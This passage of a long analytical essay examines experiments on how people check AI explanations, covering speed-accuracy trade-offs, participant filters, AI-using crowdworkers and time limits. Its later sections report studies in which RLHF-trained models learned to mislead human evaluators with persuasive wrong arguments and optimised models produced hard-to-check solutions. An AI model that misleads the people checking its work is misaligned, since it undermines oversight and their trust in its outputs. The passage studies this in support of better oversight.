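Rafiei and Rahnev then fitted the model separately to each combination of difficulty and speed pressure. Easing the pressure raised the boundary by 2.45 standard deviations and the drift by 2.89, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. People who could take their time therefore also seemed to get better evidence per second. If speed pressure only made people stop sooner, the drift would not be expected to change. *Vision for the blind* lists several other studies in which speed instructions lowered the estimated drift, and describes this as the most challenging of the anomalies.

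Some studies find that accuracy instructions don't affect drift. Thomas, Scerif and colleagues (2026), in *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, gave speed and accuracy instructions to autistic and non-autistic children aged 6 to 14. The accuracy instruction raised the boundary and lengthened the part of the response time that falls outside the modelled decision, but drift stayed the same. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow ("good enough") processing* used a task with spoken sentences, which is a little closer to checking rules. In its best model, instructions changed only the boundary, and the plausibility of the sentence changed only the drift.

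Practice may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, accuracy instructions raised the boundary throughout training but affected drift only at the beginning. Participants in the decision-set studies answered 10 to 18 questions, so they were still early in practice.

If care does improve drift, people need less extra time to keep accuracy flat. In the example, suppose concentrating harder on the difficult question raises the person's halved drift by a quarter. Staying at 95 percent accuracy then takes about 26 seconds instead of 40, but the person still has to notice that the question is hard.

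### Checking rules as a series of steps

Checking a decision set looks more like following a recipe than like watching dots. The participant finds a condition, sees whether it holds, moves to the next line and stops when there is nothing left to check. Someone who works this way takes longer on complex explanations because there are more steps, even without aiming for a particular accuracy or noticing that the question is hard.

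Suppose each step takes 3 seconds, people slip on 0.5 percent of steps, and any slip leads to a wrong answer. With n steps, accuracy is 0.995^n and the response time is 3n seconds. Going from 4 steps to 12 raises the time from 12 to 36 seconds but lowers accuracy only from 98 to 94 percent. On a yes-or-no question, where about half of the slips might still lead to the right answer, accuracy would fall only from 99 to 97 percent. The follow-up could easily miss a drop of 5 points, so accuracy would look flat in both cases.

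Instructions still matter here, because people can skip steps or do them carelessly. The diffusion model may reasonably describe a single step, such as deciding whether "coughing" appears in a line. Suppose that people who take little care slip on 2 percent of steps, and that telling them to put accuracy first makes them raise the boundary for each step by 39 percent, as Ratcliff and McKoon's students did. By the formulas above, the slip rate falls to about 0.4 percent and each step takes 44 percent longer, or 3 seconds instead of 2.1.

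| | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful (2% slips) | 92% in 8 seconds | 78% in 25 seconds |
| More careful (0.4% slips) | 98% in 12 seconds | 95% in 36 seconds |

The careful person is equally careful on every step of every question, and accuracy is still nearly flat. This seems the best way to defend the teams' explanation. The instruction makes people careful, the number of steps determines how long they take, and nobody has to judge how much extra time to spend on a hard question.

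The actual error rates were much higher than in the example, which is a problem for this account. In the clinical chunk experiment, people were right on about 73 percent of simulation questions. If all their errors were slips and the average question took 8 steps, they must have slipped on about 4 percent of steps. Accuracy would then fall from 85 percent with 4 steps to 62 percent with 12. The yes-or-no questions would also show drops of more than 10 points. But the follow-up's results for chunks are hard to reconcile with an average loss of more than about 9 points.

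If extra chunks add that many steps, most of the errors must have had a cause that doesn't get worse as the explanation gets longer. Participants may have misunderstood the question or consistently misread "or". Some may also have been guessing throughout, despite the practice filter.

### Which account fits answers that take tens of seconds

The diffusion model's developers didn't intend it for this kind of task. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only when mean response times are below about 1 to 1.5 seconds and the decision has a single stage, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what to exclude. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, are slightly less strict about times above a second. They think much longer decisions probably consist of several attempts, because people don't reach an answer the first time or don't trust it enough.

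*Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* applied a version of the diffusion model to ability tests and mock exam questions with two possible answers. The model can be a useful summary of such data, with one number for ability and another for caution, but that doesn't show that people were adding up evidence continuously for half a minute.

The step-by-step account fits decision sets better than the diffusion model does. It explains why chunks, which participants couldn't skip, slowed them so much more than extra lines in the follow-up. With the diffusion model, we would just have to assume that chunks reduce the drift more.

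People mostly took longer on questions that seem to need more steps. They took 4 to 16 seconds longer to verify an answer than to simulate one. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants first worked out what the alien should have and then compared it with the recommendation, which would add a step. Counterfactual questions should need even more steps, and they usually took the longest. The exception is the clinical chunk experiment, where people spent about 8 seconds less on them than on verification. Accuracy there was only 65 percent, so some people may have given up before finishing.

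The two accounts also make different predictions about how much response times vary. If people keep their accuracy at 95 percent by raising the boundary, the diffusion model predicts that the standard deviation of decision times will be about 72 percent of the mean on both easy and hard questions. If people work in separate steps, the relative spread should shrink as the number of steps grows, because quick and slow steps partly cancel out. For example, if the time for a single step has a standard deviation of half its mean and the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total time is 25 percent of its mean for 4 steps and 14 percent for 12. The published averages don't show this spread, and differences between people would blur the pattern, but comparing each person's own times should still show whether the relative spread shrinks as explanations get longer.

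An experiment could test the accounts more directly by showing the rules one line at a time, so that participants can't see how long the explanation will be. Participants who rely on noticing the difficulty and raising the boundary should then make more errors on long explanations, while those who just do every step should be about as accurate as before.

### Does complexity make people think more carefully?

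Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that some kinds of complexity might raise accuracy. They found that accuracy fell with more lines but seemed to rise with more chunks. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they point out that a more complex task sometimes makes people think more slowly and carefully, and sometimes just leads to more errors. They wonder whether new concepts, which slowed people down a lot, also make them concentrate the most.

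If the 2018 coefficients are linear, as their p-values suggest, accuracy appeared to rise by about 17 percentage points in the clinical domain and 9 in the recipe domain as the number of chunks went from one to five. It would be surprising if making explanations harder improved people's accuracy that much.

In the diffusion model, if extra chunks halve the drift, raising the boundary enough to improve accuracy from 75 to 85 percent increases the mean decision time almost ninefold. It seems more likely that people improve by concentrating better and making fewer slips per step, which needn't take longer. In *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, people who could earn a reward became both faster and more accurate.

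Narayanan and colleagues admit that their experiments can't test the idea. They measured response time, which rises both when people have more to read and when they read more carefully, so it can't separate the two. If anything, the times seem to count slightly against the idea. Four extra chunks slowed people by 34 seconds in the recipe domain and only 18 in the clinical domain, where accuracy rose more. Going from 2 lines to 10 slowed people by 26 to 30 seconds, and their accuracy went down. The accuracy gain from extra chunks also did not reappear in the follow-up, so it may have come from the particular questions asked in 2018.

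A proper test would make an explanation look more complicated without adding anything people need to check. If people then got more answers right, extra care would be the likely reason. Adding lines comes fairly close to this, because people can dismiss most of them quickly, and in the follow-up it had little or no effect on accuracy. New concepts might still make people more careful. If so, the effect should last at least until the next question, so people should do better right after a question with five chunks than right after one with a single chunk. Both teams randomised question order, so they could check this in their existing data.

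## How removing error-prone participants changes the results

Narayanan and colleagues also thought that their practice filter had helped to keep accuracy flat. Removing people who make many errors in the practice questions should raise accuracy in the main task, but that doesn't by itself explain why accuracy hardly fell as explanations got harder. The filter can make that fall look smaller or larger, depending on who is removed.

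### The two practice filters

After a tutorial, participants in the 2018 study answered three practice questions. The researchers analyzed only those who got all three right, or who got two additional practice questions right. That left 452 of the 600 people, or 75 percent.

Lage and colleagues gave participants three practice questions, one each for simulation, verification and counterfactual reasoning. Anyone who missed one got a second set of three, and the analysis includes only people who answered all three questions in a set correctly. That left 367 of 900 participants, or 41 percent.

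Both teams say they wanted to filter out the many participants who were "simply breezing through the experiment to get their payment". They concede that the filter may have artificially raised accuracy, since it kept only people who could already do the task reasonably well. They don't report how the excluded people did on the main questions.

Losing a quarter of the participants is not unusual in online research. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), which collected people's ratings of AI responses, removed about 25 percent of its recruits for failing attention checks, answering too fast or looking careless afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues lost about a fifth of theirs to a practice filter modelled on the follow-up's. The follow-up lost 59 percent, a much larger share.

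### Passing by luck

If the 2018 practice questions were all yes-or-no questions, like the main ones, someone who guessed every answer had a 1 in 8 chance of getting the first three right. The other 7 in 8 times, they had a 1 in 4 chance of getting the two additional ones right. In total, they passed with probability

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/4 ≈ 0.34.

So about a third of pure guessers stayed in the analysis. The researchers removed 147 people for failing the practice questions and one more for being very slow. If all 147 were guessers, there were about 224 guessers to begin with, and the 77 who passed would make up 17 percent of everyone who passed. The true share is probably lower, because some of those who failed must have been trying.

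The follow-up's filter is harder to pass by luck because every set included a simulation question, which people answered by ticking boxes. Suppose a guesser ticks an acceptable combination one time in ten. The chance of getting a whole set right is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent, and the chance of doing so within two tries is about 5 percent. By the same reasoning as before, guessers made up at most about 7 percent of those who passed.

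Accuracy on counterfactual questions was low, at around 65 percent in four of the six experiments. Even if 7 percent of the participants guessed on every question, removing them would raise that to only about 66 percent. The low scores more likely came from people who guessed only on the counterfactual questions. The practice filter was good at catching people who guessed on everything, but it would often miss people who had misunderstood one type of question. For example, someone who answered simulation and verification questions perfectly but guessed on counterfactual ones would pass each practice set half the time, and would have a 75 percent chance of passing within two tries.

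The exclusion probably also removed some people who were trying. If the practice questions had been as hard as the main ones, someone with the average accuracies from the recipe chunk experiment would have failed both sets 30 percent of the time. The practice questions may well have been easier, in which case fewer such people failed.

### What removing people does to the drop in accuracy

An invented crowd has three kinds of people. Careful people are 95 percent accurate on easy explanations and 93 percent accurate on hard ones. Strugglers try but make mistakes on hard explanations fairly often, and guessers click at random.

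| | Share of people | Easy explanations | Hard explanations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 60% | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Strugglers | 20% | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Guessers | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 84% | 78.8% | 5.2 points |
| Without guessers | 80% | 92.5% | 86% | 6.5 points |
| Without guessers and strugglers | 60% | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

Removing the guessers makes the drop larger. They get half the answers right whatever the explanation looks like, so including them hides part of the effect of difficulty on everyone else. Removing the strugglers as well makes the drop much smaller, because they are the people whom difficulty affects most. Average accuracy goes up in both cases, so we can't tell from higher accuracy whether a filter has hidden an effect or uncovered one.

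Removing a group makes the overall drop in accuracy larger if the group's own drop is below average, and smaller if it is above average. The teams said they filtered participants to remove people who rushed through for the money. If the filters had removed only those people, they would have made accuracy look less flat. The filter could help explain flat accuracy, as Narayanan and colleagues thought it did, only if it also removed a fair number of people who struggled with the task.

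Real filters can't remove exactly one group, because strugglers sometimes pass and careful people sometimes fail. The next table shows what the two practice rules would do to the invented crowd if the practice questions were as easy as the easy explanations or as hard as the hard ones. For the follow-up's rule, it assumes that careful people and strugglers find all three types of question equally hard and that guessers pass 5 percent of the time.

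| Rule | Drop with easy practice questions | Drop with hard practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 2018 rule | 5.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Follow-up's rule | 6.0 points | 4.5 points |

None of these numbers is close to 2 points. Filters with easy practice questions mainly remove guessers, because most strugglers pass. Filters with hard questions remove about half of the strugglers but also most of the guessers, and the two effects partly cancel out. A handful of questions is too few to separate people who are 93 percent accurate from people who are 65 percent accurate.

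The real crowd clearly differed from the invented one, since the follow-up's rule removed 59 percent of the real people but would remove only 23 to 32 percent of the invented ones. The filter would have a bigger effect on a crowd with more strugglers and no guessers. If half the people were careful and half were strugglers, the follow-up's rule with hard practice questions would cut the drop in accuracy from 11 points to about 8. That is a substantial distortion, but accuracy would still fall. The practice filter therefore probably can't account for flat accuracy alone, though it may have contributed.

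The follow-up study filtered participants more strictly than the first, and accuracy in the follow-up changed less as explanations got longer. We'd expect this if filtering removed people who struggled with the task. But the follow-up also used different decision sets and two more types of question, so this is weak evidence that filtering caused the difference.

### Selecting people before and after the varied questions

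The decision-set studies varied the complexity of the explanations. People answered the practice questions before they saw any of these explanations, so complexity couldn't affect who passed. The same people also answered questions about both easy and hard explanations. Removing those who failed therefore changed whom the results describe, but it didn't make the comparison between easy and hard explanations unfair.

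Selecting participants on something that happens after the treatment is riskier, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. In one of their experiments, they showed over a thousand people a short biography of a state judge. Half of the biographies also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered people's willingness to keep her in office by an average of 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves close to the judge politically, the mention of Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

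The selection caused that increase. The mention of Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. The researchers had randomly assigned people to the two groups, but by looking only at those who felt close to her, they compared different kinds of people.

Montgomery and colleagues found this problem was common when they checked 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. About a quarter of the studies dropped or selected cases based on a variable the treatment could have affected, and 47 percent either did that or adjusted for such a variable in their analysis. Montgomery and colleagues advise putting all attention checks before randomisation.

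Dropping participants who fail a check can bias the results even when failure rates are similar across groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment about nuclear strikes in which people read one of several news articles and then answered a question about its content. For two of the articles, failure rates were similar, at 6.4 and 7.5 percent. But women made up 25 percent of those who failed after one article and 64 percent of those who failed after the other, with responses weighted to match the original survey's sample, so dropping them would have removed different kinds of people from each group. In the paper's simulations, the bias from dropping people grew as more of them failed.

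In the decision-set studies, the comparison between the recipe and clinical domains does have this weakness. Each participant saw only one of the two stories, and in the follow-up the practice questions used the same story as the main ones. If the drug names confused some people who could have handled the recipe questions, the filter removed them only from the clinical experiments. To check for this problem, Lage and colleagues compared the age, gender, education and region of the people who passed in each domain and found no significant differences. That is reassuring, but people of the same age and education can still differ in how well they follow rules. Differences between the participants may therefore be part of the reason accuracy differed between the domains in the chunk experiments.

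### Response times for correct answers only

Both teams also analysed response times only for correct answers, which means they selected on something that happened after the treatment. The complexity of an explanation can affect whether someone answers correctly, so the remaining answers for complex explanations may differ in kind from those for simple ones.

Suppose people take 40 seconds on an easy explanation and always get it right. On a hard one, they work out the answer 70 percent of the time, taking 60 seconds. Otherwise they give up after 20 seconds and guess, and half of those guesses are right. The hard explanation takes an average of 48 seconds across all answers, 8 more than the easy one. The average across only correct answers is 53 seconds, 13 more than the easy one, because leaving out the errors removes half of the quick guesses.

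The bias can also go the other way. If people who can't work out the answer struggle for 90 seconds before guessing, the hard explanation takes 29 seconds longer across all answers but only 25 seconds longer across correct ones.

Both teams subtracted each participant's average time, but that doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the same person gives both kinds of answer.

Coppock (2019) discusses a similar problem in a study in which researchers emailed election officials a question about voting, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials replied to 64.8 percent of the emails with Latino names and 70.5 percent of the others. The researchers compared how friendly the replies were. But an official who would reply to one name and ignore the other can contribute to only one side of that comparison, just as a question that people get right only in its easy version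 contributes only to the response times for the easy version.

How much this matters depends on how many answers the selection discards. In the follow-up, accuracy differed by only a few points between simple and complex explanations, so the researchers discarded similar shares of answers at each level, which probably biased the measured effect of complexity only slightly. Question types are harder to compare because the selection discarded about 5 percent of verification answers in the length experiments, but about 35 percent of counterfactual answers in several experiments.

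Response times for correct answers may still include guesses. Suppose people work out 30 percent of the answers and guess the rest, getting half of those guesses right. Their accuracy is 65 percent, but more than half of the response times for their correct answers measure how long they take to guess. At 95 percent accuracy, with half of guesses still right, only about one correct answer in 19 is a guess.

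Correct-only times can still be useful, since a designer may want to know how long a successful check takes. But that is different from how much longer people spend on a harder explanation, and reporting the times for all answers as well would take little extra work.

Removing very slow people also selects participants after the treatment. In 2018, the researchers removed one person who had spent more than ten minutes on a question. In the follow-up, they removed six who had spent more than five minutes, assuming they had got distracted. Some of them may instead have been struggling with a hard explanation, in which case removing them hides part of the slowdown.

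Even a few such answers can affect an average. The recipe length experiment had 354 answers for each length. If one of them took six minutes instead of 40 seconds, the average for that length would rise by 0.9 seconds, and the estimated effect of eight more lines was only 8 seconds. The chunk effect, about 24 seconds, is too large for a few slow answers to matter much. Using medians would limit the influence of a single slow answer without removing any participants.

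### Participants who use AI

The decision-set teams had to worry about people clicking at random, and anyone repeating their experiments online today would also have to worry about people asking a chatbot for answers.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who had copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who had pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk, the website that both decision-set teams used. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and some people may have ticked the box admitting to it without reading it, but the difference between the two websites is still very large.

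The usual screens missed many of the people Xu and Malkin flagged. Removing very fast participants would not have worked, because the flagged people were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others. A comprehension question worked better, but 67 percent of the flagged people still got it right, compared with 91 percent of the others. The flagged group's lower score is odd, because all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered the question correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the written answers but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

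In a study of decision sets, participants who used AI for everything would be harder to screen out. A current model could probably work out the alien's dinner about as reliably from ten rules as from two, so complexity would hardly affect these participants' accuracy. They would pass any practice filter. They would also leave fewer traces, because they would answer by clicking rather than pasting text.

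If AI users who are 99 percent accurate on everything replace the guessers in the invented crowd, the overall drop is still 5.2 points. But the 2018 rule now reduces it to 4.9 points with easy practice questions and 3.9 with hard ones, because it removes some strugglers and almost no AI users. Filtering could make a real drop easier to see when the crowd included guessers, but with AI users it can only make accuracy look flatter.

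### When filtering is worth it

A good argument for removing guessers is that their answers add noise and carry no information about the explanations. In the invented crowd, removing exactly the guessers leaves 80 of every 100 people, but the drop grows from 5.2 to 6.5 points and the remaining answers are more consistent. If we treat the answers as independent, a researcher who kept the guessers would need about twice as many participants to detect the drop equally well.

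The intended users of the explanations also matter. A doctor who uses a system every day will have learned to read its rules, and will have more reason to care than someone paid $3 to answer questions about aliens. Participants who never understood the tutorial therefore represent that doctor poorly.

Removing participants who struggle with the task is harder to justify. Some real users will be tired or bad at following nested rules, and they are the ones most likely to approve a wrong recommendation. Without them, a study tests only whether people who find the task easier can check an AI system's output safely. Filtering out 59 percent of participants also makes it hard to say whom the remaining 41 percent represent.

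Putting the checks first also has a drawback. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it. Practice questions that people have to get right may make them more careful than they would be at work. For an experiment like this one, that is probably a smaller problem than skipping practice, since untrained people would spend the first few questions learning the task.

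### What to report

The simplest remedy is to publish the results with and without the exclusions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares labels from AI models with labels from people, reports its main results for three versions of the sample, as far as the data allow. The full sample has 165 people and the strictest has 156. One of the main effects ranges from −0.131 to −0.117, and the conclusions stay the same. A big change was unlikely because only nine people were dropped. The comparison would be much more informative for a study that excluded 533 of 900 people.

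Researchers could also try to correct for errors in the checks. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show how to do this with three imperfect checks. They reanalysed an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. Only 66 percent got all three right, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84 percent had taken in the advice, so requiring a perfect score misclassified many attentive people.

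Correcting for errors in the attention checks can also change the results. In another experiment with four attention checks, people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either public safety or free speech. The public safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 36 percentage points among all participants and by 40 among those who passed every check. After the correction, Nakamura and Imai estimated the effect among attentive people at 48 points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

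The decision-set studies also have at least three practice questions per person, so the method could be applied to them. It assumes that people are either engaged or not, that the treatment has no average effect on those who aren't, and that an engaged person's errors on different checks are unrelated. Guessers fit these assumptions well because complexity doesn't affect them, but strugglers don't, because they fail several practice questions for the same reason and complexity affects them the most.

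A table of accuracy by practice score would need no such assumptions. Aronow and colleagues support showing results separately for each level of attention, as long as the check comes before the treatment. For the invented crowd, with three yes-or-no practice questions as hard as the hard explanations, the table would look like this:

| First three practice questions | Share of people | Easy explanations | Hard explanations | Drop |
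|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 56% | 92% | 88% | 3.7 points |
| Two right | 27% | 79% | 72% | 7.3 points |
| None or one right | 16% | 64% | 57% | 6.9 points |

This table would show that difficulty affects people with imperfect practice scores about twice as much as those with perfect scores, which a single average for everyone who passed would hide. If nearly everyone in the bottom group were guessing, its drop would be close to zero instead. All 600 participants in the 2018 study completed the main task, including those who failed the practice questions, so making this table would not require another experiment.

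## What happens when the time limit is enforced

Accuracy in the decision-set pilots was much lower when the researchers asked people to be quick or gave them a time limit. In their appendices, Narayanan and colleagues and Lage and colleagues add that people tended to answer as time was running out rather than risk leaving a question unanswered.

The two appendices don't give the pilots' accuracies, time limit or number of participants. They also don't separate the effect of asking people to be quick from the effect of a deadline. Their descriptions are almost identical, so they probably refer to the same pilots and should count as one finding. Still, the pilots show that accuracy at checking decision sets doesn't stay flat when people have to hurry.

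Some of those last-second answers were probably guesses. Suppose people are right on 90 percent of the yes-or-no questions they finish and guess on the rest. If they finished only half, their accuracy would be 70 percent. If they left the other half blank and the researchers counted blanks as errors, it would be 45 percent. Answering just before the deadline is therefore sensible, but it makes the score depend partly on how well people keep track of time.

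### The prediction about time limits

Lage and colleagues predicted that a time limit would turn effects on response time into effects on accuracy. They were discussing why people were slower at verification and counterfactual questions than at simulation. If the prediction also holds for complexity, then under a time limit, going from one cognitive chunk to five should reduce accuracy more than going from 2 lines to 10, because the extra chunks added about 24 seconds and the extra lines added 8 or 9.

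The pilots could have tested this prediction, but neither appendix reports whether accuracy fell more for complex explanations than for simple ones. A 20-point loss on every question would also count as much lower accuracy, but it would contradict the prediction.

The effect of a time limit on accuracy is also harder to predict across question types, because guessing works better on some than on others. Suppose a limit stops people from finishing 20 percent of simulation questions and 40 percent of counterfactual ones, and they are 90 percent accurate on those they finish. A guess is right half the time on a counterfactual question but perhaps one time in ten on a simulation question. Accuracy is then 74 percent for both types, even though people ran out of time twice as often on the counterfactual questions.

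### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

The most direct evidence about a fixed time limit comes from a different kind of explanation, the step-by-step reasoning that language models often write out. People can read the steps to check the answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a school maths problem was correct.

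Researchers studied the effect of training on how easy a model's solutions are to check. They started with a model that had learned from human-written maths and trained it further in two ways. One rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem several times and eventually became almost unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

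The other method, checkability training, also rewarded the model when a much smaller model, the verifier, accepted its correct solutions. To keep the verifier from accepting everything, the researchers had the larger model write convincing wrong solutions and trained the verifier to reject them. They repeated this over several rounds.

Seventy-five people then judged solutions from the original model and from different stages of both kinds of training. They made 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 each. Everyone saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The researchers told people not to use calculators, scratch paper or chatbots, and warned them that they might not have time to read everything. They paid people for completing the work, didn't tell them whether their answers were right, and capped the work at four hours per person to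 limit learning and fatigue. They dropped four people who did no better than chance, a much smaller share than the 59 percent dropped in the decision-set follow-up.

According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary on the company's website, people made "nearly twice as many errors" on solutions from the model that had learned only to get the answer right as on less optimised solutions. How much this matters depends on the original error rate. A rise from 10 to 20 percent would remove a quarter of people's advantage over guessing, while a rise from 20 to 40 percent would remove two thirds of it.

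Checkability training instead made people faster and more accurate at judging the model's solutions, both correct and incorrect, over the rounds. By the end, they did about as well as with the original model. The model had also become much better at maths, though it gained only about half as much as the model trained purely for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of performance a legibility tax.

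The comparison between stages of training is imperfect. The researchers excluded problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and they seem to have done so separately for each stage. A better model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the remaining problems may be harder to check, however clear the solutions are. That could account for some of the extra errors. But people's accuracy went up during checkability training, when the model also improved, so harder problems can't fully explain the errors.

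A bigger weakness in the evidence on time limits is that nobody judged the same solutions without one. A long, rambling solution might cause errors because people can't finish reading it in 45 seconds, or because it doesn't make sense. Giving people three minutes might fix the first problem but would hardly help with the second.

In an earlier pilot with a one-minute limit, the researchers also showed 10 people the deliberately misleading solutions. People labelled a fairly high share of them correctly, but the share fell for solutions from later training rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice could have hidden part of the decline or tiredness could have exaggerated it. In the same pilot, accuracy on solutions from another training scheme didn't change significantly across rounds, which counts slightly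 against tiredness, but it is hard to be sure with ten people.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to reduce the legibility tax, an idea that Kirchner and colleagues had also suggested. One model solves the problem in whatever way works best, and another turns the first model's rough notes into a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. If this works, a hurried reader no longer has to check the rough notes.

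### Why the two designs mirror each other

Without a time limit, people can stay accurate on harder explanations by taking longer to check them. An enforced limit prevents this, so harder explanations lead to more errors instead.

Both designs measure the gap between the same two trade-off curves, one in time and the other in accuracy. For the two invented explanations from the start, the gap is 20 seconds if someone aims for 89 percent accuracy, and 10 or 11 percentage points if they have to stop after 25 seconds.

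The effect of a time limit depends on when people would have stopped without one. The invented participant stopped after 45 seconds on the easier explanation and 85 seconds on the harder one. The table shows how different limits would affect this person, assuming they work until their usual stopping point or the deadline, whichever comes first.

| Limit | Easier explanation | Harder explanation |
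|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 94% in 45 seconds | 94% in 85 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 94% in 45 seconds | 92% in 60 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 89% in 25 seconds | 78% in 25 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 78% in 15 seconds | 68% in 15 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 50% in 5 seconds | 50% in 5 seconds |

The 100-second limit has no effect, because the person has already stopped, close to the plateau. The 60-second limit interrupts people only on the harder explanation, so the two explanations differ in both time and accuracy. At 25 seconds, the times are equal and the explanations differ only in accuracy. The accuracy gap is widest, at just over 11 points, with a limit of about 19 seconds. It shrinks with shorter limits and is gone at 5 seconds, because nobody has worked anything out yet.

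If accuracy under a time limit stays flat across difficulty, it can mean that the limit was generous or that it was far too short. Accuracy near the plateau usually means the limit was generous, and accuracy near chance usually means it was too short.

The 45-second study seems to fall between these extremes. People made more errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers, and they also took longer to judge them correctly. This resembles the 60-second row, where people still have time to spare on the easier material.

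The two designs can also lead to different conclusions about which explanation is better. Suppose a short summary gets people to 78 percent accuracy within 15 seconds but never above 80 percent, because it leaves out details they need to catch some errors. The harder explanation in the table gets them to only 68 percent in that time, but it overtakes the summary after about 27 seconds. The summary would do better in a study with a 15-second limit, and the harder explanation would do better in one without a limit. Both results could be right, because readers differ in how much time they have.

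### When the limit is too short

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people more time but also much more to check. In one task, people had 3 minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage. They saw the passage, a model's choice and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, computer science and engineering students had 10 minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

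Wen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from an automatic stand-in for human ratings. For the passages, they tried one stand-in based on judgements of this task and another based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests too.

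| Task | Limit | Human errors before RLHF | Human errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. Guessing would produce a 50 percent error rate, so people started out only a little better than chance on the passages. This is roughly what we would expect if 3 minutes was too short for most of them to find the relevant part of the text and think about it.

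After RLHF with the task-specific reward, however, people did worse than chance, which the simple trade-off curve doesn't allow. The curve starts at chance because it assumes that someone with no information picks at random. But these people had the model's argument, which they could find convincing even if they didn't have time to check it against the passage. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 41 percent of its wrong answers before and 65 percent after. A tight limit may therefore do more harm when people are checking a persuasive explanation than when they are checking a plain list of rules.

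The 3-minute and 10-minute tasks are too different for a comparison of their results to show what extra time does. The correct answers for the passages come from several readers who had no time limit, which is some evidence that extra time would help with them. But those readers didn't have a model arguing for the wrong answer.

### When people don't use the time they have

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, ran a study similar to the 45-second one but with no time limit. They had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school maths problems from the same collection that OpenAI used. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, text in highlighted steps, simplified computer code, or a diagram. If a solution was wrong, the student had to point out the faulty step.

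| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Even without a time limit, people don't always slow down enough to stay accurate when a format is harder. Students with the plain text were up to 12 points less accurate than the others, but their average time was at most 7 seconds longer, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Times varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 36 to 41 seconds, so the study could have missed a modest difference in time. Any such difference clearly wasn't enough to make up for the harder format.

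One possible explanation is that students gave each solution about a minute, whatever it looked like. A limit people set themselves can work much like one a researcher sets. The decision-set teams may have avoided this by telling people to put accuracy first. More time also might not have helped, because students who overlooked a mistake in a block of text may have thought they had finished.

Nine of the ten solutions in the study were wrong, so a student who called every one wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group averaged. Finding the faulty step is a better measure because students can't do it by always giving the same answer. On that measure, the gap between plain text and diagram was even larger, at 19 points. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic and p-value for correct verdicts, faulty steps and response times. At least two of these are almost certainly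 copying errors, so it is best not to rely on their finding of an overall difference in response time.

A 45-second limit is probably tight for this kind of problem, since students with no time limit took about a minute on average. The comparison is rough because the students also had to find the faulty step, and the people in OpenAI's study had much more practice.

### Comparing several limits

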